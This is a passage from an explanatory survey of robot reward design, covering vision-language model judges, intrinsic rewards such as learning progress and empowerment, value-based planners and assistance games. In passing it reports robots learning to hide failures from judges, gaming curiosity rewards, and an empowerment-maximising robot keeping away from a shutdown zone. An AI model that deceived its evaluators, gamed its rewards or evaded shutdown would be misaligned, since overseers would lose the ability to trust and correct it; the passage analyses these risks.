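Most of these video judges scored arms with simple grippers. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. In the paper's program, MoVLR, the judge is a vision-language model that compares a video of the latest movement with the best one so far and describes what is wrong with the latest. A language model uses that description to edit the code of the reward function, so the judge's output isn't itself the reward. A planning program then finds a movement that scores well on the new version. Each round takes about ten minutes, because the planner needs no training.

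On flat, sloping and rough ground, MoVLR made the body walk further in ten seconds than two similar programs did. One was a version of Eureka that received written summaries instead of video, and the other received four still pictures. This suggests that a judge of walking benefits from seeing the whole movement. The comparison with a reward written by experts is less clear, because the paper describes MoVLR's results both as slightly below the human baseline and as consistently better than it.

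Early rounds gave most of the weight to height, speed and balance, and later rounds shifted it to foot placement and hip and knee control. With a reward found on flat ground, the body still walked 2.41 metres on rough ground, compared with 2.76 metres for a reward found on rough ground. Engineers can read and correct such a reward, which they can't easily do with a neural network. The formula can also include muscle forces and contacts that don't appear in the video. But the program keeps a new formula only if the resulting movement looks better, so a harmful force that leaves the movement looking the same would go unnoticed.

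### What a video doesn't show

Force is the most obvious thing missing from a video of a robot. An arm scratching a patient may look much the same whether it presses gently or dangerously hard. The usual rewards for the robot tasks in Christiano and colleagues' study penalise large torques, but the researchers removed these penalties because raters can't see torque. A video also doesn't show when a motor is hot.

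A judge cannot assess a robot's speed from too few frames, which matters more for walking than for moving a toy. In a single frame, a humanoid in mid-stride can look like one that is about to fall. When GPT-5 mini checked the training examples for RoboReward, it received one frame per second, so a knock lasting a fifth of a second would have had an 80% chance of falling between frames.

When a hand with several fingers holds an object, the fingers and the object hide many of the points of contact. More cameras can help, but the judge would also have to indicate when it can't see enough to judge. None of the 27 judges that Liang and colleagues tested did so, so a robot could learn to hide its failures from a model, as the robot hand did from people.

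Designers can combine a video judge with the robot's own measurements, such as joint torques or touch-sensor readings. They then have to decide how much force is acceptable and how much weight to give it, as they would in a hand-written reward.

### Whose standards the reward contains

Raters judge partly by instructions, which state the designer's priorities in words instead of as weights in a reward function. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge a hopping robot first by its movement to the right, and by its height only if the two clips were about equal on that. For a reaching arm, the instructions ranked staying at a medium distance from the target throughout the clip above being near it for part of the clip and far from it for the rest.

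RoboReward's standards come from its scoring guide, which bases the score on the final state alone, so a robot that yanks a drawer open can get the same 5 as one that opens it smoothly. Under the guide, the scorer may also treat letting go of an object at the end as a minor requirement. Each test example had one human checker, who saw GPT-5 mini's reasoning before accepting or rejecting the score, which may have made agreement more likely. Wu and colleagues' time-based labels use the pace of whoever made the recording as the standard.

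Model judges may also be more lenient than people. Liang and colleagues cite tests by Tian and others on a real robot, in which human evaluators rejected unsafe behaviour and behaviour that only resembled the task, but the learned rewards for both were too high.

People also disagree with each other, as the two raters in the BIRD study did about whether humanoids moved naturally. The Bradley–Terry formula treats a preference of nine in ten the same way whether everyone is slightly unsure or one person in ten wants something else. If half the raters always prefer the faster robot and half the gentler one, the fitted difference in reward is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared. Liang and colleagues describe Freeform Preference Learning, in which raters name the quality they are comparing. A program could then learn one reward for speed and another for gentleness, but someone would have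 to choose how to weight them.

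## Rewards the robot generates for itself

A robot with *intrinsic motivation* computes its own rewards, without being given a task or judged by anyone. The term comes from psychology, where it means doing something for its own sake, as children do when they play. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) give a practical reason for it in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. A robot that keeps learning throughout its life might need thousands of skills, and nobody could write a reward function for each. Designers can give a robot simpler versions of a task first, but they often misjudge which versions are easy for it.

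### Three intrinsic rewards

For a *prediction-error* reward, the robot needs a model that predicts its next sensor reading from the current one and its chosen action. The reward is the size of the model's mistake:

r = (actual reading − predicted reading)²

This reward makes the robot seek out whatever it can't yet predict. The robot learns efficiently this way in orderly surroundings, because its largest prediction errors show where its model most needs correcting.

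*Learning progress* is the recent fall in prediction error:

r = average error a short time ago − average error now

Oudeyer and colleagues average about 25 of the robot's recent prediction errors and compare the result with the same average from 15 attempts earlier. The robot earns a reward as long as its predictions are improving. It earns nothing for an activity it has mastered or can't learn, so it moves on to something else.

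*Empowerment* measures how much the robot's actions can influence what it senses later. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, define it for a single step as

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here s is the current state, A is the robot's action and S′ is its next sensor reading. I is the *mutual information*, which is how much information the reading gives about the action, measured in bits. The formula takes the highest value of I over every probability distribution p(a) the robot could use to choose its actions.

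If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the robot can tell apart. A robot that can stand still or step left, right or forward can end up in four places in an open room, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If there is a wall directly in front of it, stepping forward has the same result as standing still, so it can end up in only three places and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A robot that has fallen and can't get up has only one possible result, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If the floor is so slippery that every action leads to a random place, its empowerment is also 0, because the result gives no information about the action.

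A robot that maximises empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could reach next and moves to the state with the highest value. It may walk up to a cliff, because jumping is an additional option there, but it won't jump if the fall would break it and leave it with no options. Salge and Polani cite experiments in which this rule balanced a pendulum, a double pendulum and a bicycle without any reward for staying upright.

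### Why a noisy screen traps one robot and not another

Suppose a screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is always 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. The robot can also push a toy, whose movements it can learn to predict. Its error for the toy is 0.25 at first, 0.10 after 15 pushes and 0 in the end. The rewards are then:

| Reward | Screen | Toy after 15 pushes | Toy once mastered |
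|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

With the prediction-error reward, watching the screen soon gives the robot more reward than pushing the toy, and this reward continues indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever gives a return of 25. With the learning-progress reward, the screen gives no reward, and the robot keeps pushing the toy until it has learned how the toy moves.

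A robot can also get stuck like this without a screen. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs into a wall at full speed again and again because it can't predict how it will bounce. In principle it could use the laws of mechanics to predict the bounce, but it would have to know every physical detail of its body and the wall.

If the robot computes learning progress over everything it does, it can be rewarded just for switching activities. Suppose its error is 0.4 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it tracks them with its camera. Switching from gripping to tracking then counts as progress of 0.3, although the robot has learned nothing. It could keep collecting rewards by switching back and forth.

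Oudeyer and colleagues therefore have the program keep a separate record of errors for each kind of situation. It starts with a single region that contains every situation and action. When a region holds too many examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part most alike. Apart from some random choices, the robot picks the action whose region has recently shown the most progress.

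They tested this on a simulated robot with two wheels and a toy that responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. The toy moved at random when the pitch was in one range, stopped when it was in a second, and jumped to the robot when it was in a third. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. After about 250 random actions, it mostly made the sounds that brought the toy to it, which kept the distance close to zero. Later it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy, so that the distance depended on the robot's own movements. It rarely made the sounds that caused the toy to move at random.

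In 100 repetitions, the robot rewarded for learning progress learned to predict the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random. A robot that sought the largest errors did worse because it spent its time on unpredictable movements. But the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions, while the first robot was still working on the easy case.

*Curiously Adaptive Growing Intelligent Neural Gas* describes a similar test with a real screen. A robot dog sat in front of a monitor showing three circles, each moving in its own way. With a reward based on learning progress, the robot attended to the circles it could learn to predict and ignored those it couldn't. The system still had trouble with some real sensor data.

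### A robot dog on a play mat

In the Playground experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and another it could hit to make it swing. The robot could turn its head, strike with a leg, and crouch and bite. It chose five numbers that set the direction, depth and force of these movements. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. At the start, the robot had no information about how its movements affected any of these sensors.

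At first it acted at random and hardly ever bit or hit anything. In one run, which lasted nearly a day, it then went through these stages:

1. It only moved its head.
2. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
3. It struck without looking at the toy.
4. It looked around one of the objects.
5. It bit the toy that it could bite.
6. It struck the toy that it could set swinging.

The order roughly follows the number of settings the robot has to get right. Looking takes two, biting adds one more, and striking adds two.

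To see how typical this was, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a model of the play mat from them and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. Although nobody had written a reward for biting or striking, the robot reached a period of repeated, successful biting in every run and of successful striking in 78 percent. The full pattern, with looking first and clumsy attempts before successful ones, appeared in 34 percent.

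This is a clear case of a robot discovering what it can do with objects that aren't specified in its reward. But the task was much simpler than controlling a humanoid. The robot couldn't walk, its movements were ready-made, and every toy came to rest before the next action. The robot also chose each action separately, based only on the progress it expected from that action, and ignored later rewards. This doesn't work for walking, because one bad step affects all the following ones.

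### Choosing goals instead of movements

Measuring progress separately in every region becomes impractical when a robot has many joints. An arm with 15 joints has 15 angles and 15 possible changes of angle. Splitting each of these 30 quantities in half just once would give about a billion regions. Trying 25 actions in each, at one action per second, would take about 850 years.

Even a robot with few joints has more to learn than it has time for. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan (2013), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints*, give the example of a baby with a book, who could make progress at throwing it into different boxes, making it land on each side, or predicting the noise of tearing a page. A robot has to try an activity to find out how much progress it can make, and it can't try them all. So it can use learning progress to decide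 when to stop an activity, but not to choose among the countless activities it could start.

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, make the problem smaller by having the robot choose goals instead of movements. A robot that explores goals is more likely to learn to push a ball in ten directions, while one that explores movements may learn ten ways to push it forward. The space of goals can also be much smaller than the space of movements. For the arm with 15 joints, a goal is a hand position in a plane, which takes two numbers instead of 30.

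The program scores each attempt by its *competence*:

C = −(final distance from the goal / starting distance from the goal)

If the goal is 40 centimetres away and the hand stops 10 centimetres short, competence is −0.25. If the hand later stops only 4 centimetres short, it is −0.10. The program divides the goal space into regions and chooses more goals from those where competence is changing fastest, whether it is rising or falling, so that the robot also returns to skills that are getting worse.

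They compared four ways of exploring on simulated arms: goals chosen by progress, random goals, random joint movements, and joint movements chosen by progress in prediction. When the 15-joint arm could reach nearly all the possible goals, the two methods that used goals learned to reach test positions more accurately than the two that used joint movements. Random joint movements did better than those chosen by progress in prediction, which confirms that measuring progress over so many quantities doesn't work well.

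They then let the arm choose goals from an area about nine times as large as the part it could reach, and varied the number of joints. With seven joints, random joint movements could do better than random goals, many of which were out of reach. With 15 and 30 joints, both goal methods did better than both joint methods. Goals chosen by progress did best throughout. Choosing goals therefore helps more as the number of joints grows, and measuring progress mainly keeps the robot from wasting time on goals it can't reach.

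Choosing goals by progress was still the best of the four methods when the goal area was 100 times the size of the reachable area, but it did worse than random joint movements when the goal area was 400 times the size. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set at least rough limits for the goals.

The method also worked on a physical arm with eight joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by 20 percent on average. The goals could lie anywhere in a camera's view, which covered more than three times the area the arm could reach. After 57 goals, the robot chose mostly reachable ones. The test did not compare the method with others, and reaching for a point is far easier than balancing on two legs. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes later work that combines self-chosen goals with reinforcement learning.

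### Four rewards on one Lego robot

It is hard to tell which intrinsic reward is best from experiments on different robots with different learning algorithms. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, therefore tried four rewards on one robot with one algorithm. The robot was a Lego "crab" with two motors, one for the legs on each side, and sensors for the motors' positions and the body's tilt and acceleration. The rewards were:

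- *novelty*, which is high for situations the robot hasn't met recently
- *interest*, which is highest for moderately novel situations
- *competence*, which rewards the robot for repeating a situation until it has little left to learn from it
- a random number, for comparison

The robot ran five times with each reward, for about half an hour each time. Merrick measured how much of that time it spent repeating a sequence of postures, as a sign that it had learned something stable. The robot spent significantly more time doing this with novelty, interest or competence than with random rewards, though still less than half the time. The differences between these three rewards weren't significant, but five runs each could easily miss a real difference. With competence, the robot usually practised a sequence in a single, longer period, while with novelty and interest it practised in short periods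 and came back to the same sequences later.

The robot didn't learn to walk with any of the rewards. Most of what it learned was very simple, such as stopping one motor and moving the other back and forth. The rewards may not be the only reason it didn't learn to walk, since it trained for half an hour and the walking G1 needed 85 days of simulated time. But the rewards don't distinguish walking from any other repeated movement.

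Small changes to the reward formulas had large effects on behaviour. When Merrick removed the penalty for very familiar situations from the interest reward, the robot stayed in its starting posture for the whole run. A simpler robot, with one motor for all its legs, had learned to walk in a cycle of ten postures. Its reward was a variant of competence that also penalised it for keeping the same posture. That penalty puts some of the designer's knowledge about walking back into the reward.

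Novelty worked at least as well as interest for Merrick's robot even though its sensors were noisy, which seems to contradict the argument about the noisy screen. Merrick explains that random readings don't recur consistently enough for the robot to learn to seek them. This is plausible for sensor noise, which can occur anywhere, but a noisy screen stays in one place and produces something unpredictable every time the robot looks at it. Merrick's program also grouped similar readings, which removed some of the noise, and its novelty reward measured how unfamiliar a situation was rather than how wrong a prediction had been.

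### Rewarding variety

A more recent approach rewards variety itself. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, review several theories of intrinsic motivation and treat them as variations on one idea, which is to keep as many future paths open as possible. Their main example is the *maximum occupancy principle*. It gives the robot this reward at every step:

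r = H(action) + α · H(next state)

H is the entropy, which is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. The first part rewards the robot for varying its actions, and the second part, weighted by α, rewards it for reaching states that are hard to predict.

If a robot is equally likely to choose any of four actions, the first part of its reward is 2 bits per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to 200 bits over an unlimited number of steps. If a fall ends the attempt, the robot gets no reward afterwards, so it has a strong reason to stay on its feet. It may act predictably for a while, for example by heading straight for a charger, if that allows it more variety later.

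Moreno-Bote and colleagues illustrate this with the Ant, a standard simulated walking robot. It learned only to run to the right when rewarded for moving right, but it walked, jumped, turned and spun when rewarded for variety. In both cases, the attempt ended when the robot's body touched the ground. The designer set this rule, and it probably matters a lot. The simulated humanoid that could continue after a fall learned to push itself along with its hips.

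The example shows that a robot with many joints can develop several ways of moving without a reward for any of them, but not that it can use them on command. The formula can also bring back the noisy-screen problem, because if α is above zero, the robot earns a reward for unpredictable changes even when it can't learn anything from them.

### Learning without any reward

With the non-evaluative feedback that Wörgötter favours, a robot gets no rewards and only learns to start a built-in reflex earlier. He describes an obstacle-avoiding robot that he built with Bernd Porr. The robot has a touch sensor and range finders, which detect an obstacle from a distance. At first only the touch sensor affects the motors. When the robot hits something, the reflex makes it back away. The range finders always respond shortly before the touch sensor, and the program learns this connection with the following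 rule:

change in weight = μ × range-finder signal × rate of change of the motor signal

The weight sets how strongly the range finder drives the motors, and μ is the speed of learning. A filter stretches each signal over time, so the range-finder signal is still present when the robot hits the obstacle. At that moment the reflex makes the motor signal rise, so the product is positive and the weight grows. On the next approach, the range finder slightly moves the motors before the collision. After several collisions, the robot turns away in time, so the touch sensor gives no signal and the weight stops changing.

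In an area with three obstacles, the robot never needed more than ten forward collisions to learn this. According to Wörgötter, that is as fast as the best reinforcement learning methods, but those methods need someone to place the rewards. Porr and Wörgötter used the same principle to teach a robot to find food.

The method needs a suitable reflex and a signal that reliably comes before it. If the range finder can't detect a glass obstacle, the robot will keep colliding with it. The robot also learns only to use its existing reflexes earlier. A humanoid might learn to take a recovery step sooner, but it wouldn't learn to walk this way unless someone had built in the movements.

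It is debatable whether the robot learns without evaluation. The designer gave it a reflex to back away from contact, which amounts to deciding that contact is bad. Wörgötter acknowledges that the reflex implicitly contains this evaluation. The same reflex would be wrong for a robot that has to push boxes. The designer no longer has to specify how bad each situation is, but still has to know which contacts the robot should avoid.

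### Empowerment as a guide to conduct

Salge and Polani propose empowerment as a general guide to how robots should behave around people. They start from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots can't reliably apply such rules, because even people disagree about what counts as "harm". Salge and Polani want to achieve something similar without language, using three kinds of empowerment:

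| Whose actions | Whose sensors | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Person's | Person's | Protect the person and stay out of the way |
| Person's | Robot's | Stay within the person's influence and respond reliably |
| Robot's | Robot's | Avoid damage and getting stuck |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't harm the robot. If the robot maximises the person's empowerment, it stands in the beam to let the person pass, but only when the person is close enough for the beam to matter. The main argument for the proposal is that no one has to write a rule about lasers, and the same formula applies to robots with different bodies and sensors. A hand-written penalty covers only the dangers its designer thought of, while empowerment can also cover others because most injuries reduce what a person can do.

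Salge and Polani don't regard their proposal as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they expect the robot to have a main task as well. Their evidence comes mostly from small simulations and a computer game. They also describe a physical robot that used empowerment to keep away from walls and narrow gaps, but its designers had programmed it separately to follow a person.

The most serious problem is that empowerment measures how many options are available, regardless of their value. An open cupboard full of cleaning products gives a toddler more options than a locked one. A seat belt restricts a passenger for the whole journey and helps only in a crash. Over a long enough period, the formula would account for poisoning and injury, because they destroy later options. Salge and Polani make the same point about laws that limit people's freedom now to prevent damage later. But in practice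 the robot can look only a short way ahead, and they think their method best suits situations with immediate consequences.

The three kinds of empowerment can also conflict. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off when it gets too close to a person. The robot's own empowerment is zero when it is switched off, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep its distance from people. The person's influence over the robot is greatest at the edge of this shutdown zone, because one step by the person can stop the robot. Salge and Polani point out that if either the robot or the person has full control over the robot's position, the other has none.

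Someone therefore has to decide how much each kind of empowerment counts. Ranking them in strict order doesn't work, because the robot could nearly always increase the person's empowerment a little and would never get to the rest. In the computer game, a weighted sum led a companion character to save itself before it helped the player, who suffered minor damage. This may have been sensible, since a surviving companion can go on helping. Salge and Polani suspect that a robot that planned far enough ahead would need to maximize only the person's empowerment, because it would account for the fact that a broken or disobedient robot is useless. They haven't tested this.

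Finally, empowerment is hard to compute for a robot with many joints. Even with only four possible actions, there are more than a million sequences of ten. Faster approximations exist. The usual calculation also assumes that the robot chooses a whole sequence in advance and doesn't react along the way. A humanoid that followed a fixed sequence of joint angles would often fall, so the calculation could greatly underestimate how much control it has. The robot also needs a model of what its actions do, and for human empowerment it needs a model of the person's actions and senses too. Empowerment is low where the model is uncertain, so the robot tends to avoid the situations it could learn from.

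### What the designer still chooses

With an intrinsic reward, the designer doesn't have to know which toys the robot can bite or which points its arm can reach. But the designer's beliefs still influence several other choices that affect what the robot learns.

The designer's choice of sensors affects which rewards a robot generates for itself. According to Salge and Polani, a robot that senses only its position will be rewarded only for moving around, while one with a camera may also be rewarded for finding places with a varied view. In the Playground experiment, the designers put black-and-white tags on the toys and built a sensor that recognised them. Raw camera images would have given the robot millions of possible differences to predict, few of them relevant to biting.

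When a robot chooses its own goals, the designer also has to define the space of possible goals. If the goals are positions of the hand, an arm isn't rewarded for practising grasping. For a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, Baranes and Oudeyer defined goals by where the robot ended up and which way it faced. They couldn't tell in advance how far it would get, and the range they chose was more than 25 times as large as what it could reach. The method is meant to work despite such errors, but it can't add a kind of goal that the designer left out.

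The horizon, or how far ahead the robot looks, can change which place is best. For example, the earlier robot with four actions might have a wall two steps ahead of it. It has 2 bits of empowerment if it looks one step ahead, the same as in an open room. If it looks two steps ahead, it can reach only eight places (3 bits), compared with nine in the open room (3.17 bits), so only the longer horizon gives it a reason to move away from the wall.

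The designer also chooses the formula, and different formulas can lead to opposite behaviour in the same surroundings. A machine that behaves in complicated but learnable ways is attractive to a robot rewarded for learning progress, but unattractive to one rewarded for empowerment until that robot has a good model of it. Learning progress could also reward a humanoid for falling over in different ways, as long as it was getting better at predicting how it would land. The designer can add a penalty for falls to prevent this. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest combining intrinsic and other rewards in a weighted sum, but the designer then has to choose weights, and the terms can conflict, as in a hand-written reward.

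An intrinsic reward also doesn't make a robot useful. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a dishwashing robot whose reward gives extra weight to delicate glasses. If its owner moves it to a student canteen without such glasses, the reward no longer suits the job. A reward for learning or variety would suit both kitchens equally, but it wouldn't give the robot any particular reason to wash the dishes.

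## Letting the robot form goals and tying them to what people want

There are two opposite ideas about how to connect a robot's goals with people's wishes. One is to give the robot values of its own, based on what it can sense and test, and to shape them through its contact with people. The other is to give it no aim except to serve a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know.

### Values the robot can check for itself

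Programmers build assumptions into a robot's code without stating them, so the robot can't test them. Stoytchev (2009), in *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, gives the example of avoiding obstacles. Most mobile robots of the time treated any short reading from a range finder as an obstacle, so an outdoor robot couldn't distinguish grass from steel rods. He would rather have the robot drive slowly at the object to find out whether it gives way.

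Stoytchev's argument rests on the *verification principle*, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2001. According to this principle, an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. Verifying something takes action, so the robot needs a body, and what it can learn depends on its sensors and its past. A robot without a camera can verify that a cushion is soft but not that it is red. Stoytchev thinks designers shouldn't program a robot with concepts it can't verify.

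This counts against many hand-written reward terms. The G1 that Choi and colleagues trained loses a point when its hand touches a railing, but it cannot find out whether the contact does any harm. However, a robot can verify facts more easily than values. If it drives over a flower bed, it learns that flowers give way but doesn't learn that their owner minds. A defender of the principle could answer that the robot can also sense the owner's reaction, so it can predict that she will shout and check whether she does.

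In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose basing a robot's morality on such reactions and on its own bodily needs. Like Salge and Polani, they reject rules such as Asimov's, because a robot would have to understand the rules fully, foresee the consequences of its actions and perceive every situation correctly. They would start with simulated hormones and internal variables that the robot must keep within limits. These give the robot a first sense of what is good or bad for itself.

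On top of this, they describe the robot's emotional state with four numbers. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad. Frustration follows when something good fails to happen, and relief when something bad fails to happen. The overall value of the state is

V = hope + relief − fear − frustration

After an event, the new value is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected. If the robot expected praise worth 0.8 and got praise worth 0.3, the result is −0.5. Balkenius and colleagues point out that this difference resembles the δ a critic uses to learn from rewards.

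Suppose the robot sees one person hit another, and the victim cries out. The robot treats the cry as a bad outcome and lowers the value of hitting, just as if it had hit the person itself. It may also lower its opinion of the attacker and step in. The robot can therefore learn that hitting is bad without hitting anyone, and the designer doesn't have to write a penalty for it.

A cry is an unreliable sign of wrongdoing, though. Children cry when they are vaccinated, and nobody cries out at a theft that goes unnoticed. Watching someone do harm can also teach the observer to do it. Balkenius and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which children who had seen an adult attack a doll became more likely to attack it themselves. They reply that the robot also needs to understand causes, predict consequences and infer people's intentions, so that it can learn to tell a playful punch from a malicious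 one. Their paper outlines this approach without testing it in an experiment. The designer must still decide that another person's cry counts against an action, because a robot's need for electricity gives it no reason to care about anyone's pain.

In *What if*, Rolf and Crook consider what a robot with social motives, such as a need for acceptance, might do when it has no instructions. The robot might predict that its owner would be happy if there were a cake, and bake one. By the same reasoning, it might injure the neighbours' barking dog to silence it. Rolf and Crook argue that a list of rules would also fail, because nobody can foresee every new goal, and a longer list is more likely to contradict itself. They accept that a robot which learned its ethics from people could share their ethical failings, and they don't argue that anyone should build such a robot.

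### Extracting goals from a reward

The arm that Baranes and Oudeyer trained chose its own goals, but its designers had decided that a goal was a position of the hand. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, want the robot to work out for itself what its goals are about. Their method, *Latent Goal Analysis*, starts from any reward, whether a designer wrote it or the robot computes it from its own experience, and rewrites it as

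r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here c is the context (what the robot senses before it acts) and a is the action. The function h turns the context into a goal, and f turns the action into its outcome, a mapping called *self-detection*. The first term is the negative squared distance between goal and outcome. The two cost terms cover any part of the reward that depends only on the context or only on the action.

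For an arm that reaches for a cup, h could extract the cup's position, and f could compute from the joint angles where the hand will end up. If the hand stops 0.3 metres from the cup, the first term is −0.09.

Rolf and Asada prove that this form can match any continuous reward as closely as one likes. They first approximate the reward by a weighted sum of products of features. Some products combine two features of the context, some combine two features of the action, and some combine one of each. The squared distance expands in a similar way:

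−‖h − f‖² = −‖h‖² + 2h·f − ‖f‖²

Only the middle part mixes context and action. Factorising the table of weights for the mixed products gives h and f such that 2h·f equals all of those products. The cost terms then account for the rest.

There are infinitely many ways to do this. If c and a are single numbers and the reward is 2ca, two of them are

2ca = −(c − a)² + c² + a²

2ca = −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4

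In the first version, the robot reaches its goal when a equals c, and in the second, when a equals 4c. Rolf and Asada choose the version with the smallest cost terms, here the first, so that the distance to the goal explains as much of the reward as possible. But when c is positive, the reward 2ca grows with a, so the robot does best by going far past the goal. The proof shows that a reward can always be described in terms of goals, but not that a robot gets the most reward by reaching them.

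They tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints and an object that moved in a small image. The reward measured how much visual contrast the robot could fit into its field of view, which was greatest when the hand and the object were close together. The context was six numbers: the object's position, the hand's previous position and two numbers of random noise.

In five runs of a million steps each, the robot learned goals that closely tracked the object's position and outcomes that tracked the position of its own hand. The errors were about 0.05 for the object and 0.2 for the hand, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average position. The robot used these goals to practise reaching, and by the end its hand touched the object every time.

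Nobody had rewarded the robot for touching anything, but the designers had already extracted the positions of the hand and the object from the image and decided that a goal should consist of two numbers. Rolf and Asada leave open whether the goals are the robot's "own". Either way, a robot that has a goal and can detect the outcome of its action can measure its own error and learn from it, which is the kind of self-checking that Stoytchev wants.

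### From a user's purpose to apples in a pot

A robot that forms its own goals may still spend its time on skills that are useless to its owner, or look for new experiences in somebody's bag. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose to guide its exploration with a *purpose*, which is what the designer or user wants from it. They distinguish three levels:

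| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the user wants | Fruit sorted into different containers |
| Desire | The robot's internal version of the purpose, which applies anywhere | Fruit sorted into different containers |
| Domain goal | A situation that satisfies the desire in one particular place | Apples in a pot and pears on a plate, or bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case |

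The designer builds in some desires, called *needs*, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot learns others, called *missions*, from its user. Each situation has the same value for the robot's mission as for the user's purpose. For example, a desire for clean dishes would still suit Moreno-Bote and colleagues' dishwashing robot after it moved to the student canteen.

The robot first has to learn a mission that matches the purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the *alignment problem*. The user can show the robot examples, but several missions may fit them. If someone puts green apples in one bowl and red cherries in another, the robot could conclude that it should sort by kind or by colour. The user can also state the purpose in words, but the robot may understand them differently than the user does.

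How much the robot has to learn depends on what the user wants. Suppose there are ten ways to sort the fruit and the robot has mastered one. That is enough for a user who just wants the fruit put away. For a user who plans to ask for a particular arrangement later, Baldassarre and colleagues would average the robot's success over all ten, which gives 10 percent.

The *grounding problem* is working out what a desire means in a particular place. If the desire is for sorted fruit, the robot might recognise two apples, two pears and two containers, and then imagine an arrangement that counts as sorted. This depends on recognising objects correctly, so a robot that mistakes a wax apple for a real one will sort it with the fruit.

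*Arbitration* means deciding which desire to pursue first. If the desires are strictly ranked, the robot must satisfy a more important one, such as safety, up to a threshold before turning to the next. A more flexible method changes the priorities according to how well each desire is satisfied and how likely the robot is to succeed at it now.

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate their framework with an imaginary robot that gets 1 point for visiting a smiling person and up to 1 for charging when its battery is low. Its user adds a mission worth 1 point for visiting people during the day. Nothing discourages the robot from visiting them while they sleep, so the user adds up to 1 point for charging at night and a penalty of 10 for visiting at night. A robot that charges and visits someone in the same night can score −9 on its mission.

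The user is now tuning a reward by trial and error, as engineers do. But this is easier than choosing a weight for joint torque, because the user can state the wishes in everyday terms and they apply in any home. The framework is only a theory so far, so it is not yet known whether a robot could turn such wishes into the right goals.

### Seven explicit values in a simulated home

A program can also arbitrate between values that its designers have listed explicitly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built ValuePlanner, which controls a simulated household agent that has no assigned task. It has seven values, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: bodily security, a secure environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship of the home, and enrichment. An agent's personality is a list of weights w, and it tries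 to maximise

total value = Σ over all steps of (w₁ × gain in value 1 + … + w₇ × gain in value 7)

Suppose tidying a room adds 4 to stewardship and playing a game adds 3 to pleasure. If stewardship and pleasure each have a weight of 0.5, tidying is worth 2 and the game 1.5, so the agent tidies. If the weights are 0.2 for stewardship and 0.8 for pleasure, tidying is worth 0.8 and the game 2.4, so it plays the game.

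A language model proposes, criticises and revises a list of subgoals, such as a filled cup. A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that achieves each subgoal. If no such sequence exists, the language model has to correct the subgoal.

Zhang and colleagues tested five personalities, each starting once in good condition and once tired and hungry. ValuePlanner averaged a total value of 17.1, compared with 7.6 to 11.9 for four other methods, and used a wider variety of actions. Most of the advantage seems to come from criticism and revision, because the total fell to 12.4 without them. ValuePlanner's behaviour matched the assigned weights about as well as the other methods' behaviour did. All the methods received descriptions of the seven values, so the experiment compares ways of planning and doesn't show whether explicit values are better than none.

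A language model also did the scoring. This is a reason for caution, although its scores correlated strongly with the judgements of 13 people. In another test, people who watched the agent could infer its priorities better than chance.

The list of values depends heavily on the designers' model of the home. Because the agent lives alone, they left out universalism, which includes care for people in general, and merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship, which here means looking after the home. If a family moved in, the agent would have no value that covered leaving people in peace. However, anyone can read the list, see what is missing and add an eighth value. The program can't extend its own model of the world, for example by discovering that a bowl also works as a lid. It also plans whole actions, such as reading a book, and doesn't have to control any joints.

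### A robot with no aims of its own

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach and ties the robot's goal to what a person wants. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer by inverse reinforcement learning that the person wants coffee. It should then help the person get coffee rather than wanting coffee itself.

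They describe this as a game, now often called an *assistance game*, in which the person and the robot receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person prefers. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for every possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

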